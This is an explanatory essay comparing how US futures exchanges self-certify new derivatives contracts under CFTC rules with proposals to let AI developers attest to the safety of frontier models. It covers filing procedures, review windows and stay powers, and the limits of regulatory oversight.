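# What derivatives product self-certification reveals about developer self-attestation of frontier model safety

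## What is self-certification of a derivatives contract, and why compare it with AI safety?

Self-certification lets a futures exchange in the United States offer a new contract for trading by stating in writing that the contract complies with the law. Congress introduced it in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. Before then, an exchange needed approval for each new contract from its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Governments now face a similar choice over the most capable AI models. They can let a developer declare that its model meets safety requirements, or they can require the developer to wait for official approval. Derivatives regulation provides a quarter-century of experience with accepting a firm's statement first and checking it later.

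### Futures, swaps and event contracts

A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. In a futures contract, two parties agree now on the price at which one will buy a commodity or asset from the other at a future date (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2025). For example, a bakery that will need wheat in December can fix the price in June. The contract binds both sides, but either can get out early by making an opposite trade, which the CFTC's *Futures Glossary* calls offset.

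A swap is an agreement to exchange streams of payments over a set period. The Chicago Fed's *Understanding Derivatives* gives the example of an interest rate swap: a company with a floating-rate loan pays its partner a fixed rate and receives a floating rate, so its interest costs no longer move with the market. Banks and their clients used to arrange most swaps privately, and no regulator kept track of them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress brought swaps under supervision through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

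An event contract pays according to whether something happens. Platforms that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets, and they usually frame each contract as a yes/no question. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if the event occurs before the contract expires and nothing if it does not. At a price of $0.60, the buyer gains $0.40 if the event occurs and loses $0.60 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the average gain is 0.40p − 0.60(1 − p) = p − 0.60, so a trader seeking profit has reason to buy only if they think the probability is above 60 percent. A trader who thinks it is lower will prefer the "No" contract, at about $0.40. This is why traders commonly read the price as the market's estimate of the probability, which works best when many people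 trade.

Hedgers use derivatives to protect themselves against risk. An airline fixes the price of its fuel, and a hotel owner in Florida might buy a contract that pays out if a hurricane makes landfall. Speculators use derivatives to try to profit from correct predictions, and in doing so take on the risks that hedgers want to shed. The prices at which they trade can also inform people who never trade. People have disputed for decades how useful a contract must be shown to be in these ways before it can be sold, and event contracts on football games have intensified the dispute.

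An event contract can legally be a future or a swap. Dodd-Frank defined "swap" broadly enough to cover payments that depend on an event with potential economic consequences, and the CFTC holds that event contracts can meet that definition. The label matters because the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on the exchanges it licenses. State gaming authorities, many of which regard sports contracts as gambling, are contesting the point in court. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed a further rule on which event contracts count as swaps (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

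### The exchange, the clearing house and the CFTC

An exchange is a marketplace with established rules where buyers and sellers trade standardised contracts. In the United States it needs a CFTC licence as a "designated contract market", and futures and any swaps open to the general public may trade only on these licensed exchanges. Besides matching orders, the exchange writes the contract, including the date and data source that will determine who gets paid, and then polices the trading.

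The Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal statute on derivatives, sets out an exchange's duties as broad "core principles" instead of detailed instructions. An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A hypothetical contract on whether an executive will say a particular word in a speech would be a poor candidate for listing, because the executive could buy "Yes" and then say the word. The exchange must also enforce the contract's terms and watch the market for attempts to distort prices.

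The clearing house guarantees trades by becoming the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer, so neither side has to rely on the other's ability to pay. To protect itself, it collects a deposit, called margin, from both sides before the trade. At the end of each day it reprices every contract, and whoever has lost money must cover the loss before the next session. For example, a trader who has agreed to buy 5,000 bushels of wheat owes $500 after the price falls ten cents a bushel in a day. If the trader cannot pay, the broker may close the position.

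If the deposit doesn't cover a loss, the clearing members, which are the firms that deal directly with the clearing house, share the rest. They therefore carry part of the risk of every contract the exchange lists, even if they think the exchange should not have listed it.

The CFTC supervises all of this. Congress created it in 1974, when futures trading was about to spread from farm goods to interest rates and stock indexes. It licenses exchanges, writes rules under the Act, watches trading and prosecutes violations. It is meant to have five commissioners, no more than three from one political party. It also relies on the industry to supervise itself, and it counts exchanges, among others, as self-regulatory organisations. Certification by an exchange therefore fits an older arrangement in which the exchange already did much of the policing.

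### Certification and prior approval

Under self-certification, an exchange files a written statement with the CFTC that a new contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's rules, and may open trading on the next business day without the CFTC's approval. If the CFTC later finds a fault, it must use its other powers.

Prior approval is the opposite rule, under which nobody may sell the product until the regulator approves it. The difference is clearest when the regulator does nothing, whether because it is content, overworked or undecided, since the product then stays off the market under prior approval but stays on sale under self-certification. Self-certification also shifts the work of assessing compliance to the company offering the product. In a proposed rule of June 2026, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC wrote that the prediction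 market "bears the burden to assess and certify compliance" of its event contracts.

An exchange may still ask the CFTC to approve a contract. According to the CFTC's *Self-Certification Filing Procedures*, the exchange may certify the contract and start trading while the request is pending.

An exchange that self-certifies a contract certifies that it is lawful, not that it is useful or benefits the country. Before 2000, an exchange also had to show that trading in the contract would not be "contrary to the public interest". Congress removed that test for futures when it introduced certification, then restored a narrower version ten years later for event contracts alone. Dodd-Frank's Special Rule lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity, if the CFTC finds the contract contrary to the public interest.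 How the agency should use this power is still unsettled. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported the approval of new regulations on it on 4 December 2026.

### Why set AI developers beside exchanges

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though the laws that regulate such models define them differently. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. For example, a framework might commit the developer to withhold, until adequate safeguards exist, any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

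An attestation is a developer's formal statement that a model or the company's conduct meets a stated requirement, with legal consequences if the statement is false. It makes factual claims, such as that the company ran the tests or that the results stayed below the threshold, whereas a framework is largely a plan. An independent audit goes further, because an outside body with access to non-public evidence examines the developer's claims.

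Little published work compares derivatives certification with AI attestation, and the parallel is inferred from the position of the firm that signs. In both cases, the firm knows more about the product than the official who receives its statement, and the firm also stands to profit once the product is released.

An exchange knows more about its contract than CFTC staff do, because it designed the contract and studied the data that will settle it. The staff begin with whatever the exchange has put in the filing, which can be very little. In July 2026 the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight objected to broad, template-style filings that covered many possible event contracts with a single certificate. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) reported the division's complaint that the practice limited its ability to tell whether an exchange had supplied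 the required information and analysis. An AI developer has an even larger knowledge advantage. It trains the model, chooses the tests and sees results that it may never publish. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but before release they depend on the access the company grants them.

In both industries, the firm best placed to notice a defect also loses the most by reporting it, because it has an interest in releasing the product. An exchange earns fees when people trade, and a competitor that lists a contract first may keep the customers. An AI developer earns revenue from a model that people can use, and it also has competitors.

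Both industries also move faster than their overseers. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 account of prediction markets, an average of five new event contracts were listed each year between 2006 and 2020, compared with 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. Event contracts are still a small part of the business. The CFTC put their 2025 trading volume at more than $25 billion, against a notional value of around $31 trillion for the futures market it regulates. But the CFTC was shrinking while listings multiplied. A letter on the site of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), dated 21 July, says CFTC staff has fallen 25 percent since January 2025 and asks Congress's auditors to investigate. The agency's inspector general also lists workforce management among the CFTC's main challenges in *Management and Performance Challenges* (CFTC OIG, 2026).

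Former leaders of the agency were blunter in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*. At the time, only one of the CFTC's five commissioner seats was filled, and the agency was advertising eight open positions, two of them for student volunteers. Timothy Massad, a former chair, acknowledged that a sole commissioner might act faster but thought the quality of regulation suffered.

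If officials know less than the firm and have too few staff, it seems sensible to have the firm assess its own product, since waiting for approval would delay good products without catching many bad ones. But the same officials would also struggle to notice when a certification is wrong, which is a reason against self-certification. Which consideration matters more depends on the product and on what happens after a mistake.

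### Four points of comparison

The comparison turns on four matters.

- What the firm certifies. An exchange vouches for a contract whose terms fit in a document and whose legal requirements have decades of practice behind them. A developer might attest that it followed its own safety framework, or that the model is safe. The second claim is far larger, and a company could make the first one truthfully about a model that later does great harm.
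- When review happens. It can come before release, within a fixed period afterwards, or only once something has gone wrong. For exchanges the law lays down review windows, the periods in which the CFTC can examine a filing or object to it before a legal consequence follows.
- Whether anyone can undo a mistake. An exchange can halt trading in a faulty contract, and much of the damage consists of money that somebody can in principle pay back. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people have already downloaded.
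- Who pays for a false certificate. This covers the penalty on the firm that signed as well as the loss itself. When a trader defaults, margin and the clearing members absorb much of the loss, and both are in place before trading starts. Harm from an AI model may fall on people who never dealt with the developer, and nobody has collected a deposit on their behalf.

An analogy between two industries can suggest hypotheses about these matters, but it proves nothing by itself. Suppose that certified futures contracts have rarely caused serious trouble. Certification may be the reason, because it made exchanges think before they listed a contract. Or the reason may be daily margin payments, the exchange's licence and its duty to police its own market, or the familiarity of products such as wheat contracts. There would be little reason to expect the same result from a developer's attestation unless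 certification itself prevented the trouble, and even then the evidence would have to come from AI.

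## Why did Congress stop requiring approval of each new contract?

From 1974 until Congress changed the law in December 2000, every new futures contract had to pass the public interest test and get the CFTC's approval. Exchanges had complained for two decades that approval took time and money, and they thought traders could decide for themselves which contracts were useful.

### The economic purpose test

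The public interest requirement began as a compromise. In 1974 the House of Representatives proposed requiring exchanges to show that businesses could use each contract to hedge or discover prices. The industry objected, according to the law review article *License to Deal*, and the Senate substituted a vaguer phrase about the public interest. The committee that reconciled the two bills then wrote in its report that the Senate's phrase included the House's "economic purpose" test, so the new CFTC required every contract to pass both tests.

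The CFTC issued Guideline No. 1 in 1975. The guideline required an exchange to show that it could reasonably expect commercial users of the commodity to rely on the contract for pricing or hedging "on more than occasional basis", as the CFTC recounts in its June 2026 proposal on prediction markets. For a wheat contract, that meant arguing that farmers and millers would use it regularly.

The exchange also had to show that the contract would be hard to manipulate. For a contract that ends in delivery of goods, this depends on how much of the commodity qualifies for delivery. If the supply is small, one trader can buy most of it and then charge an inflated price to sellers who have promised to deliver. The CFTC's *Economic and Public Interest Requirements for Contract Market Designation* (1999) mentions a rule of thumb for preventing this, which limits each speculator in the delivery month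 to contracts for a quarter of a low estimate of the supply. If that estimate were enough grain to fill 4,000 contracts, the limit would be 1,000.

The CFTC loosened the guideline three times. In 1982 it accommodated contracts on financial instruments and indexes, and contracts that settle in cash. In 1992 it stopped asking for separate proof of regular commercial use, reasoning that well-drafted terms usually implied an economic purpose. In 1999 it let exchanges fill in charts instead of writing long explanations, and reuse studies by trade groups and consultants. By then exchanges had little to prove about a contract's usefulness, but they still had a good deal to prove about manipulation. The CFTC had become more explicit about that risk, and it required a numerical estimate of deliverable supply over the objection of the Chicago Board of Trade.

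### The case against approval

A CFTC advisory committee questioned the economic purpose test as early as 1976. It argued that people use futures prices to decide how much to produce, store and consume, so an actively traded contract should benefit the economy "unless it has a flaw". If a contract failed to attract traders, there were usually no further consequences. The committee therefore wanted the CFTC to refuse a contract only if it found that trading it would be against the public interest. It feared that requiring proof of usefulness in advance would hamper innovation, especially because exchanges often revise their contracts.

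Exchanges took up the argument at congressional hearings in 1982, but Congress kept the test. Clayton Yeutter of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said the marketplace should decide whether a lawful contract was useful. Lee Berendt of Comex, a metals exchange, thought approval "could be left to free market forces", and Alvin Donahoo of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange called the process "very costly and time consuming".

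In practice the test was permissive. During the 1980s and 1990s, the CFTC approved futures on stock indexes, consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC wrote that nobody had ever used an economic purpose standard to prohibit a futures contract, and concluded that the test had limited relevance.

The test may still have had an effect. An exchange was unlikely to spend months preparing an application for a contract it could not justify, and it could change a proposal before the CFTC decided. The manipulation review seems to have worked partly in this way. The CFTC explained in 1999 that when deliverable supplies were low, it approved a contract only after the exchange had exhausted other sources of supply and, if necessary, set low limits on traders' positions. The review could therefore improve a contract without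 a refusal. The CFTC also had a position to defend in 2026, since it was arguing that Congress had not revived the old test in the Special Rule of 2010.

### What the Act of 2000 changed

The CFTC had already begun to reform itself when, on 13 December 2000, it issued a framework that replaced what it called "one-size-fits-all" regulation with broad core principles, partly to help American exchanges compete. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act two days later, before the framework could take effect, as the CFTC noted in its later rules. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), a report on an earlier version of the bill, gives the bill's aims as legal certainty, more competition and less systemic risk. The Act is better known for freeing many swaps from the requirement to trade on an exchange.

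After Congress repealed the public interest requirement, futures exchanges no longer had to show that a contract was useful. They still had to make sure it was hard to manipulate, now under a core principle, but they could certify this themselves.

An exchange could still ask for approval, and on easier terms. Before 2000, the exchange had to demonstrate that it complied. Under the U.S. Code (2000), the CFTC had 90 days to decide and had to approve the contract unless it found a violation. These terms were close to what the advisory committee had recommended in 1976.

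Much of Guideline No. 1 also survived. The CFTC wrote in 2026 that it had withdrawn the guideline after the repeal, but a 2008 version of its *Industry Oversight* web page still listed the guideline as the source of the economic requirements for contract terms. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, labeled "formerly Guideline No. 1", now covers similar material. Like the old guideline, it calls for the contract's terms and a description of the underlying market, but an exchange has to supply this evidence only if the CFTC requests it.

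### How much faster, and how many more

By the usual account, self-certification made listing a new contract much faster. Gorham and Kundu write in *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges* that an exchange used to need months, and sometimes over a year, to prepare the document justifying a contract. The CFTC then had up to 12 months to approve it. Exchanges told Congress that their European competitors could get approval in weeks. After the Act, an exchange needed only a copy of the contract and a certifying letter, and could list the contract the next day.

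This comparison leaves out the fast track the CFTC introduced in 1997. Under it, some cash-settled contracts counted as approved as soon as 10 days after filing, and others after 45 days, unless the CFTC notified the exchange otherwise. By mid-1999, according to the CFTC, 59 contracts had gone through the fast track and 55 through ordinary review. For many contracts, then, the Act shortened the official wait from a few weeks to a day. Removing the justification requirement may have saved exchanges more time, although the 1999 charts had already reduced that work.

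The number of new products rose sharply after the Act. Giancarlo (2018), in *Remarks of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo before the Market Risk Advisory Committee*, counted 793 products approved between 1922 and the Act, about 10 a year, and 12,016 self-certified in the 17 years after it, about 700 a year. For financial products alone, the totals were 494 and 1,938. Giancarlo did not say how many products exchanges had submitted for approval since 2000, so these figures do not show what share of new products were self-certified, but the CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024) describes certification as the typical choice.

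Some exchanges still sought approval. The CFTC product database for 2001 shows the two big Chicago exchanges certifying new contracts, while the newcomer BrokerTec obtained approval for its Treasury futures. Perhaps a new exchange wanted the reassurance. Approval didn't bring it customers, and its contracts were no longer trading by 2003.

Counts of filings exaggerate the growth in futures that people traded. Gorham and Kundu counted only futures with some trading volume, and left out options, futures on single stocks and several hundred energy products that traders arranged privately and then cleared through an exchange. By their count, launches averaged about five a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 15 in the 1970s, then climbed from the 1990s to a peak of 65 in 2007.

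| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the filing | Months, sometimes over a year; less paperwork from 1999 | A copy of the contract and a certifying letter |
| Official wait | Up to 12 months; 10 or 45 days on the fast track from 1997 | Next-day listing |
| Products counted by Giancarlo | 793 approved, 1922–2000 | 12,016 self-certified by January 2018 |

The shift to electronic trading also contributed to the increase. Chicago's two large exchanges began moving seriously from trading floors to screens in 2003 and 2004, when the all-electronic German exchange Eurex opened a rival in the city. A new electronic contract needed only a little server space, rather than space on a trading floor and people to trade it there. Gorham and Kundu credit both the Act and electronic trading, but the two effects can't be cleanly separated in their data.

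The Act alone made next-day listing possible, but its share in the growth of launches is uncertain. In 1998, when approval was still compulsory, exchanges launched 32 currency futures, 31 of them on what became the New York Board of Trade. A busy year was possible under the old law, at least once the fast track existed. Competition between near-identical contracts reached its low point in 2004, more than three years after the Act. The average number of such rivals per product then rose from about 1.5 to about 3.75 by 2010, which fits the arrival of electronic trading better than the change in the law.

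Most new contracts fail. Among the new contracts Gorham and Kundu studied, the median lasted three years, and slightly more than half did not trade in their fifth year. *Competition and innovation in U.S. futures markets* (2008) reports that about 59 percent of the futures ever launched, and 73 percent of the options, no longer traded. Contracts also failed often before 2000. An earlier study Gorham and Kundu cite found that only about a quarter of contracts launched between 1960 and 1977 reached 10,000 trades in their third year.

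So approval had not been selecting the contracts that would succeed, and the committee of 1976 was largely right about what happens to unwanted contracts. Whether certification led to weaker contracts is harder to tell. The average lifespan fell from 8.7 years for contracts launched in the 1980s to 3.7 years for those launched after 2000, but the data end in 2010, when many of the newer contracts were still trading.

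Heavy trading also doesn't prove that a contract benefits anyone beyond the traders. Beylin (2025), in *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation*, argues that new products have drifted away from hedging and pricing through a series of steps, most of which seemed reasonable on their own. These steps led to contracts on how long a Taylor Swift album would top the charts. Automation has made such contracts cheap to launch, and Beylin wants the CFTC to remove those that do little for hedging or pricing. Some exchanges have also changed their position. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange wanted the market to judge new contracts in 1982, but in 2025 Terry Duffy, head of its parent company, was among the exchange chiefs who criticised self-certification at an event that FOW (2025) covered. They said it risked creating uneven regulation.

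### Does a bad AI model just fail?

The advisory committee considered only futures, so applying its reasoning to AI is an inference. The reasoning seems to hold for a model that is merely poor. If a coding assistant keeps producing faulty programs, its users notice and switch to another. The developer loses money without an official having to judge the model's usefulness beforehand.

A dangerous model may still satisfy its customers. Suppose a model is excellent at planning laboratory work, and the same skill lets it guide a novice through making a pathogen. Thousands of researchers might pay for the model without ever seeing the problem. Any harm would fall mostly on people who had never bought it, so strong sales would not be evidence that the model was safe. Competition could make matters worse, because safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, and a developer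 that adds them may lose customers to one that does not.

Some popular futures contracts have done damage. Maine potatoes were the most important contract on the New York Mercantile Exchange until 1976, the year of the committee's report. Then, according to Gorham and Kundu, traders on both sides of an expiring contract played a "reckless game of bluff" that ended in a major default, and the exchange shrank to a fraction of its former size. The committee had allowed for such cases with the words "unless it has a flaw", but no one could tell from trading volume alone which contracts had one.

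A developer has reason to fear the lawsuits and lost business that would follow a disaster. But that pressure depends on the developer foreseeing the danger and on someone being able to trace the harm to its model.

The committee's argument is a good reason not to make exchanges prove that a contract is useful, but it doesn't justify accepting their word that a contract is hard to manipulate, since a contract that is easy to manipulate can still trade heavily. To justify that, the exchanges had to argue that delay was harmful. An AI developer's safety attestation resembles the certification about manipulation, so its supporters need to argue that waiting for an official would do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent. The CFTC's fast track complicates this argument, because it removed much of the delay while still giving officials a chance to object before trading began. A similar fast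 track for AI would protect the public only if officials could find a dangerous flaw before the deadline.

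## How does a certification filing work, and what can the regulator do about it?

CFTC Regulation 40.2 sets out what an exchange must file to self-certify a new contract, and gives the agency a few powers to use if it doubts the certification. Unlike under the 1997 fast track, officials have no general power to object to the contract before trading starts.

### What the exchange files

An exchange files through the CFTC's online portal and includes the contract's terms and conditions. For a wheat future, these cover the grade of wheat, the contract size, the delivery points, the trading hours and any limits on price moves or on the size of a speculator's position. For a swap, they include the payment formula and the prices used in it. The exchange also gives the date it intends to start trading.

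The certification itself covers every legal requirement that applies to the contract, so an exchange cannot certify only the ones it has looked into.

The exchange must support the certification with a "concise explanation and analysis" of the contract, the underlying commodity and the contract's compliance with the law. It must either attach the documents it relied on or use their contents and cite the sources. When the CFTC (2024) last amended the regulation, it said that for a contract that ends in delivery of copper, it would expect the exchange to name the industry standard for the metal, estimate how much copper of that standard is at the delivery facilities and explain how it used the estimate to limit speculators' positions. For a future on the S&P 500 share index, which settles in cash, the exchange would describe how the index works, how often new values appear and why the industry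 considers it reliable. The CFTC estimates that a product filing takes 22 hours on average.

The copper estimate is much like the evidence exchanges had to supply before 2000, but now no official has to be convinced by it before trading opens.

When it files, the exchange must also post the filing on its website and certify that it has done so. It may black out information it wants kept confidential, but it must justify this to the CFTC in detail and put the sensitive material in a separate appendix. If CFTC staff refuse the request, the exchange can appeal to the agency's general counsel. The contract's terms are always public. Traders, clearing members and rival exchanges can therefore read much of the case for a contract before trading begins, though they may have only a day to do so.

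The CFTC must receive the filing by the open of business on the business day before trading starts. A business day runs from 8:15 a.m. to 4:45 p.m. Washington time and excludes weekends and federal holidays. If a filing arrives before 8:15 on one business day, the exchange can list the contract at 8:15 on the next. An older guide on the CFTC's website gives the deadline as the close of business, but the regulation sets it at the open.

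Staff could hardly study every filing in that time. Pham (2023) reported in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Effective Self-Regulation* that the CFTC's market oversight division reviewed 1,145 product filings in the 2022 fiscal year, or four to five each working day, as well as 1,054 rule filings. Pham called the increase in new binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing, "unsustainable".

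### Is there a ten-day review?

The U.S. Code imposes a wait of ten business days after a certification, during which the CFTC can issue a stay, but only for a "new rule or rule amendment". That provision does not mention contracts, and Regulation 40.2 has no ten-day period. Some court papers mistakenly say that the CFTC has ten business days to review a new contract.

The CFTC confirmed this reading in 2024. Better Markets, a nonprofit group, had asked it to add a ten-day review for new contracts and give itself the power to stay those that raised novel or complex issues. It pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had adopted a ten-day period for products on the swap platforms it supervises. The CFTC declined, replying that the Act provides neither the review period nor a comparable stay for certified contracts.

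The confusion probably comes from the CFTC's definition of a "rule", which includes a contract's terms and conditions. An exchange changing a contract it already lists therefore usually has to file a rule amendment and wait ten business days, so it can launch a new contract faster than it can change an existing one. The CFTC can stay an amendment because it is novel, but it cannot stay a new contract for that reason, even though new contracts seem more likely to raise novel issues.

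The lack of a review period also helps explain why a new contract needs more paperwork than a rule. In 2011 the CFTC decided to require supporting documents for certified contracts but not for certified rules. It reasoned that exchanges already had a good reason to explain their rules properly, because staff could stop a rule from taking effect until they had adequate information. Staff cannot delay a new contract this way, so they depend more on the exchange's initial filing.

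### Questions and stays

CFTC staff can ask an exchange at any time for evidence that a contract complied with the law when it opened and still does, and Regulation 40.2(b) requires the exchange to provide it. The regulation sets no deadline for the answer, and trading can continue in the meantime. In 2024 the CFTC wrote that replies had been late many times, which suggested that exchanges had certified contracts before preparing the analysis. If an AI law copied this arrangement, an official could question a developer's test results, but the model would stay on sale while the developer prepared an answer.

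Stopping a contract is much harder. Regulation 40.2(c) lets the CFTC stay a listing only while it pursues a case against the exchange for filing a false certification, or while a petition to change the contract's terms is pending. The petition relies on section 8a(7) of the Act, which, as Pham explains, allows the CFTC in certain circumstances to "alter or supplement" an exchange's rules.

The agency therefore cannot stay a new contract on suspicion alone. Suppose staff read a filing on Monday and think that traders could easily manipulate the price that settles the contract, but they cannot yet prove it. The exchange could start trading on Tuesday. To stay the contract, the agency would first need a formal case or petition, and the commissioners would have to make the decision themselves, because the regulation forbids them to delegate it to staff. If the filing were a rule change instead,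 a "potential inconsistency" with the law would justify a stay, and a division director could impose it after consulting the agency's lawyers.

Even this narrow power is open to dispute. The Act's provisions on certification mention a stay only for rules. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that runs a futures exchange, argued in its comments on the 2024 amendments that the CFTC had no statutory authority to reject or stay a certified contract. The CFTC left Regulation 40.2(c) in place.

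In its June 2026 proposal on prediction markets, the CFTC described its authority to stop certified event contracts as limited. It can still bring an enforcement action if an exchange breaks the filing rules or a core principle, and the Act gives it separate emergency powers. It can also open a 90-day review of event contracts on subjects such as war or gaming. If a novel product combines features of a security and a future, a formal request by the CFTC or the SEC for a decision on which of them has jurisdiction also suspends the certification until they settle the matter.

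Some problems may never reach this stage. The CFTC invites exchanges that are unsure about a contract to talk to staff before certifying it. As with the old manipulation review, these talks may lead an exchange to change a contract without any formal action by the agency.

### Certifying a class of swaps

Regulation 40.2(d) lets an exchange certify many swaps in a single filing, but only if they are based on what the Act calls an excluded commodity. This category includes interest rates, economic indexes and events that are beyond the traders' control and have economic consequences. Swaps on securities or minor currencies do not qualify.

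Every swap in the class must use the same pricing source, formula, procedure and method for calculating payments, and these must match the ones used in an earlier product that an exchange certified or the CFTC approved. The swaps must also involve the same currency or currencies. For example, after certifying a two-year swap on a published dollar interest rate, an exchange might certify five-year and ten-year versions together if the calculation is identical.

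The exchange files much less than it would if it certified each swap separately. It must still certify compliance and post the filing, but the regulation does not require it to include the terms and conditions or the explanation and analysis. This makes sense if the new swaps differ from the old one only in small ways, because the earlier filing already explains the important parts.

This reasoning applies less well to event contracts. Two contracts might take their results from the same news agency and pay $1 by the same formula, although one depends on rainfall and the other on whether a politician makes a particular remark. The second is much easier to manipulate, and the shared pricing source does not reflect that difference.

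The CFTC can order an exchange to withdraw a class certification and submit the swaps one by one, without first starting a case. However, the exchange can still self-certify each one with an explanation.

### Approval, rule changes and clearing houses

An exchange that wants more legal certainty can ask the CFTC to approve a contract. Changes to existing contracts and to the rules of exchanges and clearing houses follow their own procedures. The table reflects CFTC regulations as of July 2026.

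| Regulation | What it covers | Time for review | If the CFTC does nothing | Grounds for objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2 | Certification of new contracts | None, but the exchange files one business day ahead | Trading can start | No objection procedure; a stay requires a false-certification case or a petition to change the terms |
| 40.3 | Voluntary approval of contracts | 45 days, plus up to 45 more | The contract counts as approved | Violation of the Act or CFTC regulations |
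| 40.4 | Material changes to certain agricultural contracts in which traders hold positions | 45 days, plus up to 45 more, under the procedure in 40.5 | The change counts as approved | Inconsistency with the Act or CFTC regulations |
| 40.5 | Voluntary approval of rules | 45 days, plus up to 45 more | The rule counts as approved | Inconsistency with the Act or CFTC regulations |
| 40.6 | Certification of rules, including most changes to contract terms | 10 business days; a stay adds up to 90 days | The rule can take effect | For a stay: novel or complex issues, an inadequate explanation or a potential inconsistency with the law. For a final objection: an actual inconsistency |
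| 40.10 | Changes that could materially affect the risks of a systemically important clearing house | 60 days, plus 60 more for novel or complex changes | The change can go ahead | Inconsistency with the Act, CFTC regulations or certain Dodd-Frank standards |

Approval under Regulation 40.3 is milder than strict prior approval, because a contract is approved by default if the CFTC does not respond within 45 days. The CFTC can extend its review to 90 days if the contract raises novel or complex issues, if the submission is incomplete, or if the exchange does not answer questions fully and on time. Any longer extension needs the exchange's written consent. If the exchange makes a substantive change that the CFTC did not request, the 45 days start again.

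Asking for approval also carries a risk that an exchange avoids by certifying without asking. Under the regulation, if the CFTC refuses approval, its refusal is "presumptive evidence" that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same contract, or one that is substantially the same. An exchange that certified it anyway would invite a false-certification case, which would allow the CFTC to stay the listing.

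In one situation, an exchange must get approval rather than certify. This applies when it wants to make a material change to the terms of a future on a farm product named in the Act, such as wheat, for a delivery month in which traders already hold positions. Changing the required quality of the wheat, for instance, could make those positions more or less valuable after both sides have committed themselves. The CFTC regards a change as immaterial if it should not affect the value of existing positions or a reasonable trader's decisions about them. An exchange can certify an entirely new wheat contract overnight because nobody holds a position in it yet.

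Certified rules get more scrutiny than certified contracts. If the CFTC stays a rule under Regulation 40.6, it must invite public comments for 30 days. The rule takes effect after the 90-day stay unless the CFTC has objected that it is inconsistent with the law, so the CFTC can delay a rule for being novel but cannot block it for that reason. The exchange must also report any substantive opposing views from its board, members or market participants that it did not act on. Regulation 40.2 does not require this for new contracts, so an exchange can certify one without telling the CFTC that its clearing members think it is dangerous.

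A council of federal regulators designates some clearing houses as systemically important because their failure could threaten the financial system. These clearing houses must give the CFTC 60 days' notice of a change that could materially affect their risks, such as a new method for calculating margin, and send a copy to the Federal Reserve. If the CFTC asks for more information, the 60 days run from the day it receives the answer. A clearing house that replies slowly therefore delays its own change, whereas an exchange that is slow to answer questions about a certified contract can keep the contract trading. In an emergency, the clearing house can make the change first and notify the CFTC within 24 hours, but the CFTC may order it to reverse the change.

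### A filing on a Monday

Suppose an exchange submits a new wheat futures contract at 8:00 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. If it certifies the contract, trading can start at 8:15 on Tuesday. If the filing arrived at 9:00 on Monday, it would miss the open of business and trading could not start until Wednesday. If the exchange asks for approval instead, the contract counts as approved on Thursday 15 April unless the CFTC refuses or extends its review.

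The other procedures apply to changes, so suppose a similar wheat contract is already trading. On the same Monday, the exchange files changes to that contract, and its systemically important clearing house gives notice of a new margin method.

| Date in 2027 | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | The certified new contract opens for trading (40.2) |
| Monday 15 March | A certified change to trading hours takes effect (40.6) |
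| Thursday 15 April | The CFTC's silence counts as approval of the new contract (40.3), or of a material change to delivery terms for a month in which traders hold positions (40.4) |
| Friday 30 April | The clearing house introduces its new margin method (40.10) |
| Sunday 30 May | The approval reviews end, if the CFTC extended them for the full period |
| Thursday 10 June | A stay on the change to trading hours ends, if the CFTC imposed it on 12 March |
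| Tuesday 29 June | The clearing house review ends, if the CFTC extended it |

Suppose that on Wednesday 3 March, staff begin to suspect that the exchange has overestimated the supply of wheat for the new contract. If the exchange has asked for approval, staff have six weeks to examine the estimate before anyone trades, and can extend the review if the exchange's answers are incomplete. If the exchange has certified the contract, people are already trading it while staff request the data. Unless the commissioners act, the contract could trade on about 30 days before 15 April.

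The clearing house may delay a launch even when the exchange does not have to wait. If the new contract could not trade safely without the new margin method, the exchange might have to postpone the launch until 30 April, even though it certified the contract in a day. The review of the clearing house would then give officials time that the law does not give them for the contract itself.

### The 2024 amendments

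The CFTC adopted its latest amendments to these procedures on 12 September 2024, and they took effect on 9 December. Many were administrative, such as abolishing the cover sheet for filings and no longer requiring exchanges to recertify a contract after a long period without trading. The CFTC also gave itself more grounds for extending an approval review. The most disputed change requires the explanation and analysis in a certification filing to be "complete" as well as concise.

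The CFTC said it had received many filings with only cursory support, and mentioned contracts on new commodities such as rare earth metals. It maintained that a complete explanation need not be exhaustive and that the amendment did not expand what exchanges already had to provide. Two derivatives trade associations, ISDA and FIA, supported the change because CFTC staff needed full information about new kinds of assets, such as cryptocurrencies. Cboe, which runs several exchanges, worried that filings would fill up with irrelevant material.

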